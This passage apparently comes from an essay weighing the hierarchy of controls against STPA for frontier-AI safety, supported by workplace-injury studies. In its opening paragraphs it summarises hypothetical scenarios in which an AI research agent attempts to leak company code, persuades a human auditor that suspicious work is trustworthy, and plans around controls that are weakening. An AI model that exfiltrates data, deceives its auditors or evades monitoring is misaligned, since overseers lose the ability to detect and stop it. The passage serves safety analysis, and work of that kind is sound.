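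*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to an AI agent that does research inside a company and might leak the company's code. In one resulting scenario, staff detect an attempted leak but delay the shutdown because the research is urgent and they lack the authority to insist. The company loses its code even though the detector and the off switch both work. In another scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor that suspicious work is trustworthy.

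Carlucci and colleagues used STPA alongside a method that examines how normal variations in work can combine. They describe how a company's controls could all weaken at once. Exceptions to access rules accumulate, staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the same number of reviewers face more and more code. Each change is reasonable, but all respond to the same pressure to work faster, so controls that began as independent would increasingly let the same problems through. Reviewers may also read an agent's explanation along with its code and end up checking whether the explanation sounds right.

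These scenarios are plausible, but neither study observed them in a company. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their scenarios because the necessary data are not public. Their method for studying normal variations assumes that everyone is trying to do the job well, so it does not cover a model that plans around its controls. A company with limited time still has to decide which measure to build first, and it cannot do that from a list of possible interactions.

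### What combined programmes achieved

The injury studies partly support Leveson, because programmes that combined several measures often worked. Dyreborg and colleagues give an odds ratio of 0.62 (0.40–0.96) in the first year for programmes that addressed both individual workers and the workplace. Gershon and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.29 (0.19–0.46) for needlestick injuries at a hospital that introduced safer devices, new disposal systems and new procedures together. The improvement lasted through six years of follow-up.

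The hospital's programme also included engineering controls, as did every programme that addressed both workers and workplace and was tested in a randomised or controlled before-and-after study. The West Virginia loggers' initiative included no engineering controls and had no measurable effect.

This does not establish that a combination works better than a good barrier alone. The pooled figure of 0.62 is a weaker effect than the 0.28 for engineering controls, although the intervals overlap and the programmes dealt with different injuries. Lipscomb and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of individual measures when they followed builders who used nail guns. Over four years, as safer triggers and training both became more common, the injury rate fell by 43%, a trend just short of statistical significance. In every year, the triggers prevented more injuries across the workforce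 than the training did.

The evidence therefore favours building a programme around an engineering control and adding the rules, training and checks that keep it working. Leveson's objection is a strong argument against using only one measure from the top of the list, but a much weaker argument against ranking the measures.

### Which parts of the ranking survive

The measures at the top of the ranking hold up best when the hazard adapts, provided nobody can easily restore the capability that was removed. If a capability is really absent, an attacker gains nothing from a thousand more attempts, and the protection does not depend on several layers failing independently. Leveson's approach agrees with the hierarchy here, since it also aims to design hazards out where possible.

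Engineering controls should still rank above administrative ones for accidents and careless use, where nobody is looking for gaps. They should also rank higher against determined attackers if they close a route completely. The case is weaker for a barrier that has to recognise danger, because its advantage over a rule depends on how many attempts an attacker gets and how quickly someone reacts to the first success. Both of these depend partly on administrative controls.

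The bottom tier is more useful than its rank suggests. A hospital that has repaired its network is safer whichever company's model an attacker uses, and it stays safer even if that company's refusal training, classifier and account checks all fail at once. A company's own safeguards are rarely as independent of each other, because the same executives can usually weaken all of them.
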